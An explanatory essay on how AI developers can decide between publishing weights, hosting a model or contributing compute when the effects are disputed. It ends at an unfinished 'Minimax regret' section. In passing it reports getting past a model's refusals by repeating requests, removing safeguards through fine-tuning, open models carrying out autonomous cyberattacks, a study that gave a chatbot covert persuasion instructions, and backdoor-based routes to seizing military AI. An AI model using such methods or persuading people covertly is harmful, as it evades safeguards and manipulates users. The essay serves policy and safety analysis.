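# How AI developers should decide on open weights, deployment and compute when the effects are uncertain

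## The three decisions and what can be undone

After training an AI model, a company must decide whether to publish it for anyone to download, run it as a service on its own computers, or keep it in-house. It can also give any spare computing power to outsiders who want to train or run their own models. Experts disagree about how AI will affect growth, jobs, public opinion, security and the distribution of power, so the company usually has to choose before anyone knows the consequences. It can change most of these choices later, but publishing a model is almost impossible to undo.

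### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A chatbot runs on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network produces the outputs its developer wants. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for tying release decisions to demonstrated safety, defines weights as the numbers that determine how the model prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it.

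People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Fine-tuning lets people without that much money adapt an existing model to uses such as a minority language or medical note-taking, but it also lets them remove the model's protections.

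Developers build those protections, or safeguards, into both the model and the service that hosts it. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, which puts that safeguard in the weights. Around the hosted service, they add monitoring, filters that screen requests and answers, and bans for abusive users. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the service's safeguards. The model may still refuse requests, but the user can train the refusals away, and can sometimes get past them without any training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, met occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, a downloadable Chinese model, in its work for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Its testers got past them by repeating the request a few times.

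An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that imposes few conditions, and for an AI model the term also implies training data and training code. Bengio and colleagues explain that Meta's Llama models do not qualify, because Meta attaches restrictive terms and withholds the training code. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) classed Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models as open-weight and gave OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, as an example of open source. Data and code matter a good deal to a scientist who wants to reproduce a model, but they matter much less for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and retrain it.

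### Publishing, hosting and contributing compute

Under hosted access, people use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software send it requests. The weights stay on the developer's servers and every request passes through those servers, so the developer can watch for abuse, limit how much anyone uses, block an account or shut the service down. This control has drawbacks for users. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that monitoring raises concerns about surveillance and privacy, and that a hosted model can change without notice.

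Once the weights are public, the developer can control users only through a licence. Some licences allow nearly anything, while others add conditions. Lambert cites the licence for Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, under which firms that sell access to the model need a separate agreement above a $20 million threshold. Courts have tested few of these terms. A licence may well restrain a large company with lawyers and a reputation, but it will do little to restrain a criminal running a private copy.

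Contributing compute means giving or lending processor time, for instance as free cloud credits. Solaiman and colleagues note that such credits help researchers with little money and that malicious actors can misuse them. A provider can stop the computing at any time by closing the account, but it has no control over the weights of a model the recipient has already trained and saved elsewhere. The provider knows who holds the account and how many processors are running, but may know little about what the work is for.

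| | Publishing weights | Hosting the model | Contributing compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer withdraw it? | No | Yes, for all future use | Yes for future computing time, no for models already trained |
| Can it observe use? | Not on other people's machines | Yes | In part: accounts and volume, less easily the purpose |
| Can it exclude users? | Only on paper, through a licence | Yes, account by account | Yes, by refusing or closing an account |
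| Who gains control? | Anyone with the weights and the hardware to run them | The developer keeps it | The recipient, over whatever the computing produces |

The dispute over openness is sharpest for the last row. When a model is hosted, one company decides who may use it, for what and at what price. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the benefits of open weights include distributing power, making safety research easier and reducing single points of failure. It also acknowledges that opening some models could enable acute misuse, and that keeping others closed could concentrate a great deal of power.

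Hardware limits how widely that power spreads. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, on one's own premises takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, even when the model is compressed. At about $25,000 each, the processors cost about $200,000, not counting servers. Renting hardware costs less upfront, and small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer. But a university department without a budget gains little from being able to download a very large model for free, so a developer who publishes weights to spread power has reason to consider compute as well.

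### Why the choice runs one way

A developer that hosts a model can publish the weights later. Moonshot did roughly this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, releasing it in October 2026 and opening the weights in November, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall them. Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take one down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

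Flaws are also harder to fix once a model's weights are public. If a hosted model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the host can fix it once for everybody. The publisher of an open-weight model can offer a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and every product built on the old weights still has the flaw. According to AISI, the options to monitor use, update safeguards, control access and withdraw a model are "lost permanently" after an open release.

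Permanence is also part of what users of open models want. AISI lists as a benefit that the provider cannot change or discontinue a model once people have it. A clinic that uses a downloaded model for its record-keeping can keep patient data on its own machines, and no supplier can withdraw the model. A developer could not guarantee this continued access if it kept the power to revoke it.

Holding back also has lasting effects. A team that could not study a model for six months cannot recover that time, and a company that uses a closed model to build a dominant position may keep that position after it opens the weights. Shutting down a hosted service ends access but does not undo what people have already done with it. Closed weights can also leak. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data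 centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief would have everything a downloader has, and the developer would have prepared nobody for it. So the asymmetry is a reason to want more evidence before publishing than before hosting. How much more depends on the harm done by waiting, which for a weak model may easily exceed the risk of publishing.

### History, 2019 to 2025

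In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI declined to publish the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It first released a much smaller model, then larger versions in steps, with time between them to study risks and benefits. This procedure is now known as staged release. Meanwhile, according to OpenAI, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model, GROVER, and also withheld its large versions.

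OpenAI completed the staged release of GPT-2 in November 2019 by publishing the weights of the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Larger language models from other developers had appeared since August, which weakened the case for caution, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give later developers a complete example of a staged release. The case shows that a closed model can be opened in stages, but it provides little evidence of how well staging contains harm, because GPT-2 was weak by later standards.

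Meta became the best-known publisher of open weights with LLaMA in February 2023, followed by Llama 2 that July and the Llama 3 series in 2024. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days each major open-weight model came after the first publicly available closed model to score as high on a general capability index. By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024.

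DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published R1 in January 2025. R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and Raschka puts its lag at 130 days, longer than Llama's. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 nearly six years earlier. Before the release, OpenAI tested versions that it had deliberately retrained for harmful purposes.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

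Chinese companies now publish the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi series and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes GLM. DeepSeek and Alibaba also remain active. In the United States, Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, and Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI all offer open-weight models. People use these models for serious work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the technology industry, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its business. They thought nobody had done economically valuable work with DeepSeek's earlier R1 model.

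Open-weight models lag by a few months on general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, by Raschka's measure, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release. This lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open release, so by 3 December Kimi's was 93 days. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, found an average lag of four months from January 2026 into the spring. Its 2025 figures, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce, showed a lag of around a year.

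The lag between open and closed models in hacking ability bears more directly on the release decision. In July 2026, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The low and high figures come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. The other test uses "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step without help. On a 32-step range that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the range result less because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly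 shorter.

Later measurements fall within that band. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's separate cyber index. On 8 December AISI reported that the gap "has broadly held". On three new test networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, which is a lag of about five months. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on the smallest network Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to rank them. Each success cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so the result does not show that either model could break into a well-guarded company.

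The same Kimi model was thus about two months behind on a general index and about five months behind on hacking. A developer who wants to know how soon others will match a particular dangerous ability needs the lag for that ability, because the general figure could be off by a factor of two or more. Cloutier and colleagues also warn that a fixed set of tests distorts comparisons over long periods, because every benchmark reflects the era in which it was designed.

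Open models can also be much less capable than the leading models even when they are only months behind. In results that NIST, the US standards agency, published in July 2026, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. The American models were only months older than their open rivals, but they came from a period of very fast improvement.

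All these figures measure the lag from when a closed model becomes available outside its developer. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same level earlier in private. A company deciding about an unreleased model could therefore be further ahead of open models than the published lags suggest. The lead is still unlikely to last. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders in spring 2026. Within about five months, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), described an open-weight model that could also build complete cyberattacks on its own. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI's tests point the same way. Martin quotes an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open-weight models will likely reach the level of today's best closed models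 in 2027.

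## Finding which expert disagreements bear on the decision

A disagreement among experts about AI's general effects bears on a developer's decision only if the developer would act differently depending on which side is right. The developer cannot settle these disagreements, but it can set most of them aside. To apply this test, it needs to know what each side expects and why, because there is often a narrower dispute behind the headline positions that matters more.

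### Growth and productivity

Economists' estimates of what AI will add to growth differ by a factor of more than ten. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts Daron Acemoglu of MIT at the sceptical end. Acemoglu divided the economy's work into tasks and calculated that realistic near-term use of AI would add about 0.07 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. In his account, most tasks now exposed to AI are worth little, or AI can't yet do them reliably, or both. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used a different estimate of which tasks AI can do and got 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. They expect the gain to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of new ideas.

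Forecasts of very fast growth assume that AI will be able to do research as well as produce goods. Extra output would then pay for more machines, the machines would find better methods, and those methods would raise output again, so growth would accelerate. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of "explosive growth" by 2100 if someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour. Some of this literature discusses growth of around 30% a year, at which an economy doubles in under three years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%.

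From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast each outcome first without assuming any particular rate of AI progress, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave that scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows each group's median forecasts for around 2050. For comparison, about 62% of American adults now work or look for work, and the richest tenth of households held 71% of wealth in 2023.

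| | Yearly GDP growth, all things considered | Yearly GDP growth, rapid AI progress | Adults working or seeking work, rapid AI progress | Wealth held by richest tenth, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55% | 80% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% | 75% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% | 80% |

The AI specialists expect more growth than the economists do, but no group's median is close to 30%. Economists who expected modest growth despite powerful AI most often cited slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers, for example, all took decades to show up in productivity. The survey may still understate the case for fast growth. Its interface displayed historical data prominently, which could have pulled forecasts towards past trends, and Karger and colleagues concede that their sample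 may miss the people in the industry with the most extreme expectations. Respondents to a related panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely, but their economic forecasts were similar.

The best-known estimate of what AI has added to US output so far, about 0.3% of GDP, is easy to misread. It measures the effect of spending on buildings and chips and leaves out whatever people produce with AI, so it supports neither Acemoglu nor his opponents. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to compare the present with a history in which the data-centre boom never happened. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its old trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of that paid for imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. So the boom had raised GDP by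 only about 0.3%, or 0.6% counting the rise in share prices that came with it. Furman cautions in *What If?* that the Fed's model tends to show small responses, partly because of its limitations. The buildout is still huge, and Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* gives a projection of $10.3 trillion for 2025 to 2032.

Furman sees signs of a productivity gain but calls them "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), attributes the recent pickup in US productivity mostly to causes older than generative AI. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the opposite view, that firms spend years reorganising around a new technology before they see much benefit, and that American firms have now started to see it.

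### Jobs

The early evidence on jobs has more than one possible explanation. Karger and colleagues describe an American study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI spread. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI. If AI were the cause, the fall should be larger at those firms, so a general weakening in demand for junior staff may explain part of the drop. Carollo and colleagues judge AI's effects on the labour market so far to be small and somewhat mixed.

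Forecasts differ more sharply. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The median economist in the survey expects 6% in 2030 even with rapid AI progress. The economists worry instead about labor force participation, which falls when people give up looking for work and no longer count as unemployed. Under rapid progress, they expect AI to account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050. They also expect real median household income to reach $100,000, up from about $81,000 in 2023.

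### Persuasion

Two large experiments in 2026 seem to have produced opposite results on whether chatbots can change public opinion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading chatbots with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a chatbot or a person trying to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

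Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group. The AI beat them by 4.6 points, even though they had picked the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

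The AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what people fear a chatbot company might do. They recruited 3,160 American voters who had already used a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation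 with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale combining three questions, the covert effect was barely detectable, about a tenth the size of the open one.

The covert chatbot had few openings to argue and raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economic topics. When the chatbot did raise it, it spent a median of 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But rarity doesn't explain everything, because users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more of its arguments and were no more persuaded. On average, the group with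 the covert chatbot also rated it as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

The two experiments are fairly consistent. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of a long argument with an AI, and Velez and colleagues found that such arguments are rare in ordinary use. The effect of the open conversation also looks larger because Velez and colleagues measured it immediately afterwards. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, so much of the 21-point shift would probably have faded too.

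Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise separates the ability to persuade from influence in the world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. That is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because a one-point shift would be hard to notice, and Velez and colleagues point out that a shift that size could matter in a close election. Their study also tested only a change in the chatbot's instructions, whereas retraining can make a model more persuasive, and anyone who has the weights can retrain it.

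### Concentration of power

Many experts fear that AI will leave a few companies or governments with too much power. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On average, those who rated this risk saw an 18% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, or 11% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. "Catastrophic" harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as the global collapse of democracy. The risk category also included unfair distribution of AI's benefits. The experts may therefore have been rating different outcomes, such as a very expensive monopoly or a dictatorship.

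*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a lead could become permanent. One route is a military takeover, in which somebody gains control of an army's AI systems through a hidden backdoor or through instructions that an insider has planted. Another is economic, which the paper illustrates with a toy formula in which an economy's size at time t is e^(t^n). If n is 1, growth is exponential, and a group that is ahead by a fixed amount of time stays ahead by a fixed ratio. If n is greater than 1, the growth rate rises over time, so the same lead in time produces a ratio that grows until it is overwhelming. For example, if n = 2 and the leader is 0.1 units of time ahead, its economy is e^(0.2t + 0.01) times the size of the follower's, which is 1.2 times at t = 1, 2.7 times at t = 5 and 7.5 times at t = 10.

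The argument depends on growth that keeps accelerating, which Acemoglu and most of the surveyed economists do not expect. It also assumes that the follower never shortens the delay by copying or buying what the leader has. *AI and the Economy* (2026) says that AI strengthens established firms, but argues against lasting dominance because new technologies have repeatedly displaced firms that once looked unassailable. *How to Count AIs* (2026) says there is a good chance that the gains will go to the few companies that own the technology, though it treats this as a hard economic question and notes that people will still be able to vote and regulate. Saeri and colleagues cite the reply that governments and companies have had to heed ordinary people partly because they needed their labour, so strikes and even votes may carry less force if AI does the work.

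It is also unclear where power lies in the AI industry. Hackenburg and colleagues note that persuasive AI could help small charities compete with rich campaigns, but that its suppliers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Publishing weights would weaken that control. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, argues that research on concentration in AI has looked mostly at the models, although a few firms control key points further up the chain. If those firms hold the power, publishing one more model does little to spread it. Spreading power does not guarantee safety either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that wide access raises the problem of who can monitor powerful capabilities, and that the outcome depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions.

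### What more evidence could settle

These disputes are of different kinds, and a developer can expect research to resolve some of them and not others.

| Disagreement | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Has AI already reduced the hiring of young workers? | Facts | Employment records matched to data on which firms use AI |
| When will AI surpass people at most tasks? | Speed | Time, with tests of new models along the way |
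| How much would such AI raise growth or concentrate power? | Causal models | Evidence on adoption and competition could narrow it, but history offers few close parallels |
| Is a richer but more unequal country better off? | Values | No measurement |

Disagreement about how fast AI will improve is easily confused with disagreement about what it will do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that forecasters mostly agree about economics and differ over how quickly AI will improve. Karger and colleagues checked this by splitting up the spread in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. Over 80% of the spread was individual economists' own uncertainty. Another 16% came from economists who expected different growth under the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% came from disagreement about which scenario was coming. So about 98% of the disagreement between economists concerned AI's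 effect on the economy, and about 2% concerned how fast it would improve. The true split is probably less extreme, because two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may picture quite different AI systems.

A developer thinking of waiting for the experts to agree should care who is right. If Cunningham is right, each new generation of models will bring the experts closer together, but if Karger and colleagues are right, the experts could still disagree about growth for years after AI surpasses people at most tasks. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

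Disagreements about values can persist even where forecasts match. The economists and the public in the survey expected almost the same growth to 2030, yet 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee and only 14% of the economists did. The economists even expected the guarantee to raise participation in work more than any of the other five policies. Some may have objected to its cost or side effects, but a better forecast of employment probably wouldn't have changed their minds. A developer also makes a value judgment when it weighs a small risk of disaster against a modest benefit to many people, and it can't leave that judgment to its forecasters.

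### Applying the test

Most disputes about AI in general compare a world that has the technology with one that lacks it. But the technology exists whatever a developer chooses, and the developer decides only whether to release one more model, and in what form. A dispute can therefore be very important to the world and still have no bearing on that decision.

Suppose a company has a mid-sized general model, about as good as several that anyone can already download, and its advisers disagree about how much AI will add to economic growth. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points of extra growth would be worth about $21 billion after one year, and the 1.3 points at the top of Aghion and Bunel's range would be worth about $390 billion. If withholding this model would forfeit one-thousandth of the gain, because most of its would-be users would pick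 another model, publishing it is worth $21 million on the low estimate and $390 million on the high one.

The dispute about growth affects the decision only if the expected harm from publishing is between $21 million and $390 million. Above that range, at $1 billion for example, the company should hold the model back whichever growth estimate it uses. The expected harm from this model is $5 million, which is below the range, so the company should publish on either estimate. The possibility of 30% growth doesn't change this, because that forecast concerns machines that can replace most human labour, and publishing another mid-sized model brings them no closer. The dispute about jobs doesn't affect the decision either, since an employer who wants to replace junior staff with AI can use one of the other models.

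The dispute about whether power comes from controlling AI models or from controlling chips and data centres can bear on the decision. For example, a developer might want to publish a much stronger model so that fewer organisations depend on a single hosted service. It has in mind 100 newspapers, universities and small firms that now do. After weighing the risk of misuse, its board decides that publishing is worthwhile if at least 30 of them would run the model independently. Advisers who think power comes from controlling models expect 60 to do so. Advisers who think it comes from controlling chips and data centres expect five, because few could afford the hardware for a very large model and the rest would have to rent it from the same few cloud companies. The developer should publish if the first group is right, but if the second is right, it should keep the model hosted and consider paying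 for computing power instead.

When a dispute matters to the decision, the developer can often replace it with a smaller question that it can answer. For example, it can ask the 100 organisations what hardware they have, what they could afford and whether they would use the model, instead of developing a theory of power in the AI industry. It can have most of the answers within weeks.

Whether the dispute over persuasion bears on the decision depends on the model. Velez and colleagues separately tested the two models behind their chatbot in single open conversations. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations, and the closed Claude Sonnet 5 moved it by 0.82. A political campaign can therefore already download a persuasive chatbot, and a developer whose model persuades no better has little reason to care whether Tadepalli is right. A developer whose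 model persuades far better than anything downloadable would need to know whether campaigns can get voters into long conversations without paying them, and whether anyone would notice if they did. Outside auditors can detect a change in a public chatbot's politics by questioning it, but they cannot question a private copy.

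## Choosing a rule when the probabilities are disputed

After a developer sets aside the disputes that don't affect its decision, one that does may remain. The developer would publish if one group of experts is right and hold back if the other is, but it has to choose before anyone can tell which is right, so it needs a decision rule. Several rules are in common use, and they can lead to different actions on the same facts, especially when experts disagree widely. Experts disagree very widely about extreme risks from AI. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites forecasts in which the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by a factor of about 100.

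Suppose the only dispute at a developer is whether publishing a model's weights would have mild or severe effects. The developer can publish now. It can host the model for a year, learn which is true, and then publish only if the effects would be mild. Or it can withhold the model altogether. The payoffs below are net benefits to society, in units of, say, $10 million. Regret is the gap between an action's payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances.

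| | Effects mild | Effects severe | Expected value at a 5% chance of severe effects | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +10 | −40 | 7.5 | −40 | 40 |
| Host for a year, learn, then decide | +7 | −2 | 6.55 | −2 | 3 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Hosting loses 3 units if the effects are mild, because people get the weights a year late. It loses 2 units if the effects are severe, because some misuse happens on the hosted service before the developer finds out.

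### Expected value

An action's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. At a 5% chance of severe effects, publishing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5 and hosting is worth 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 2 = 6.55, so the developer should publish. If the chance of severe effects is p, publishing is worth 10 − 50p and hosting is worth 7 − 9p. The two are equal when p is 3/41, or about 7%. The developer should host the model when p is between about 7% and 78%, and withhold it when p is higher.

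Expected value uses everything the developer believes, including how likely each outcome is, and an organisation that makes many decisions of similar size will do best on average by following it. But the answer here depends on whether the chance is 5% or 10%, and few people could justify choosing one figure over the other. A good average also doesn't help a developer facing a single loss too large to recover from. The developer can partly meet this second objection by entering payoffs that reflect the full size of the loss. If the payoff for severe effects is −400 instead of −40, publishing at a 5% chance is worth −10.5, and expected value rules it out, as any cautious rule would.

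A developer with no idea of the probabilities might treat every possibility as equally likely, which Gustafsson calls the Laplace Rule in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*. If mild and severe effects are each given a probability of 50%, publishing is worth −15 and hosting is worth 2.5, so the developer hosts. But if someone divides "severe" into four kinds, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud and propaganda, mild effects become one possibility in five. Hosting is then worth −0.2, so the developer withholds. The decision changes only because the list is longer, so equal probabilities are a less neutral starting point than they look.

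### Option value

Two papers explain why an irreversible decision deserves special treatment even when the rule is to maximize expected value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows what it will be worth intact. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk, because they evaluate later choices using only what they know now, although they could wait and respond to what they learn. The value of being able to respond is called option value, or "quasi-option value" in this branch of economics.

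In the table, hosting loses only 2 units if the effects are severe, because the developer learns this during the year and keeps the weights closed. If it learned nothing and published after the year anyway, it would lose another 40. The information therefore saves 40 units whenever the effects are severe. This saving is the source of option value, and it averages 2 units if the chance of severe effects is 5% and 4 if the chance is 10%. The year's delay loses 3 units if the effects are mild and 2 if they are severe, or just under 3 on average at either probability. The developer should therefore publish at 5% and host at 10%. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, derived the same test for companies building factories, which should commit only when the cost of waiting exceeds the expected value of what they would learn.

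The test also shows that irreversibility doesn't always justify waiting. At 5%, the option value is positive, but the developer should still publish. Fisher and Hanemann made this point in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), replying to a critic who had confused the value of the information with the net benefit of waiting. The value of the information is never negative, but it may be smaller than the loss from delay. Arrow and Fisher had already written that an irreversible action may still be worth taking after the analyst reduces its benefits to reflect the lost flexibility.

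Economists later found exceptions to the 1974 result when the decision-maker can choose how much to invest. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the genuine exceptions are special cases and probably unimportant in practice. They matter even less for weights, because publishing a model is an all-or-nothing choice, which the original proof covers.

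Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive even if the expected value of publishing stays the same. Suppose that publishing would bring +11 in the mild case and −59 in the severe one. With a 5% chance of severe effects, its expected value is still 7.5. Hosting would bring +8 in the mild case, again 3 less than publishing, and still −2 in the severe one, so its expected value rises from 6.55 to 7.5, the same as publishing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) proves a general version of this for companies deciding whether to adopt AI, run a pilot or wait. More uncertainty raises the value of piloting and waiting and leaves the value of committing at once unchanged. Tewari, a venture investor, adds that a pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. The model leaves out competitors, which is a serious omission for a developer with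 rivals about to publish.

### When waiting teaches nothing

According to the OECD, option value requires a chance to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. Suppose the developer learns nothing from the year of hosting that changes the odds. This might happen if it fears what people would do after retraining the weights, because it would learn very little about that from ordinary conversations on its servers. If it publishes at the end of the year, it gets +7 in the mild case and −42 in the severe one, compared with +10 and −40 for publishing at once. Waiting a year to publish is worse in both cases, so no probability of severe effects can justify it.

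The developer should then publish if the chance of severe effects is below 20% and withhold if it is higher. It might also host the model permanently, but it would have to defend that as a form of release in its own right, without appealing to what it would learn during the year.

Most real trials fall between these extremes. Suppose a year of hosting would expose severe effects only some of the time, and the developer publishes if it finds nothing. At a 10% chance of severe effects, hosting first is better than publishing immediately only if the year would expose them at least 73% of the time. At a 20% chance, 35% is enough. Before it delays a release, a developer should therefore be able to say what it expects to observe and how likely it would be to notice a problem, because waiting without such an account has a downside and no clear benefit.

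### Maximin

Maximin means choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. The worst results in the table are −40, −2 and 0, so a developer using maximin withholds. The rule needs no probabilities, which is its main attraction when experts cannot agree on any, and it guarantees that the developer will not cause a disaster by publishing.

The central objection to maximin, as Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe it, is that it depends only on the worst case, however low or unrepresentative its payoffs are. Its guarantee can therefore require giving up far more than it protects. If hosting led to a loss of 0.01 in the severe case instead of 2, the developer would still withhold, giving up a likely gain of 7 to avoid that possible loss. It would also pass up the chance to learn from a year of hosting, which would settle the question completely for a loss of at most 2. The statistician Leonard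 Savage objected in 1954 that somebody who follows the rule may ignore even extensive information, as Sadler (2015) recounts in *Minimax and the value of information*.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but names four conditions under which it is attractive. One is that the worst case is very bad and not improbable. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then reach the same answer, as it does in the table once the chance of severe effects exceeds about 78% and even hosting has a negative expected value. Maximin adds something distinct only where the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can estimate its likelihood even roughly. A developer should also check that withholding is safe. If a delay would leave hospitals without defences against attackers who already have a similar model, withholding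 has a bad worst case too, and maximin may no longer favour it.

### Minimax regret

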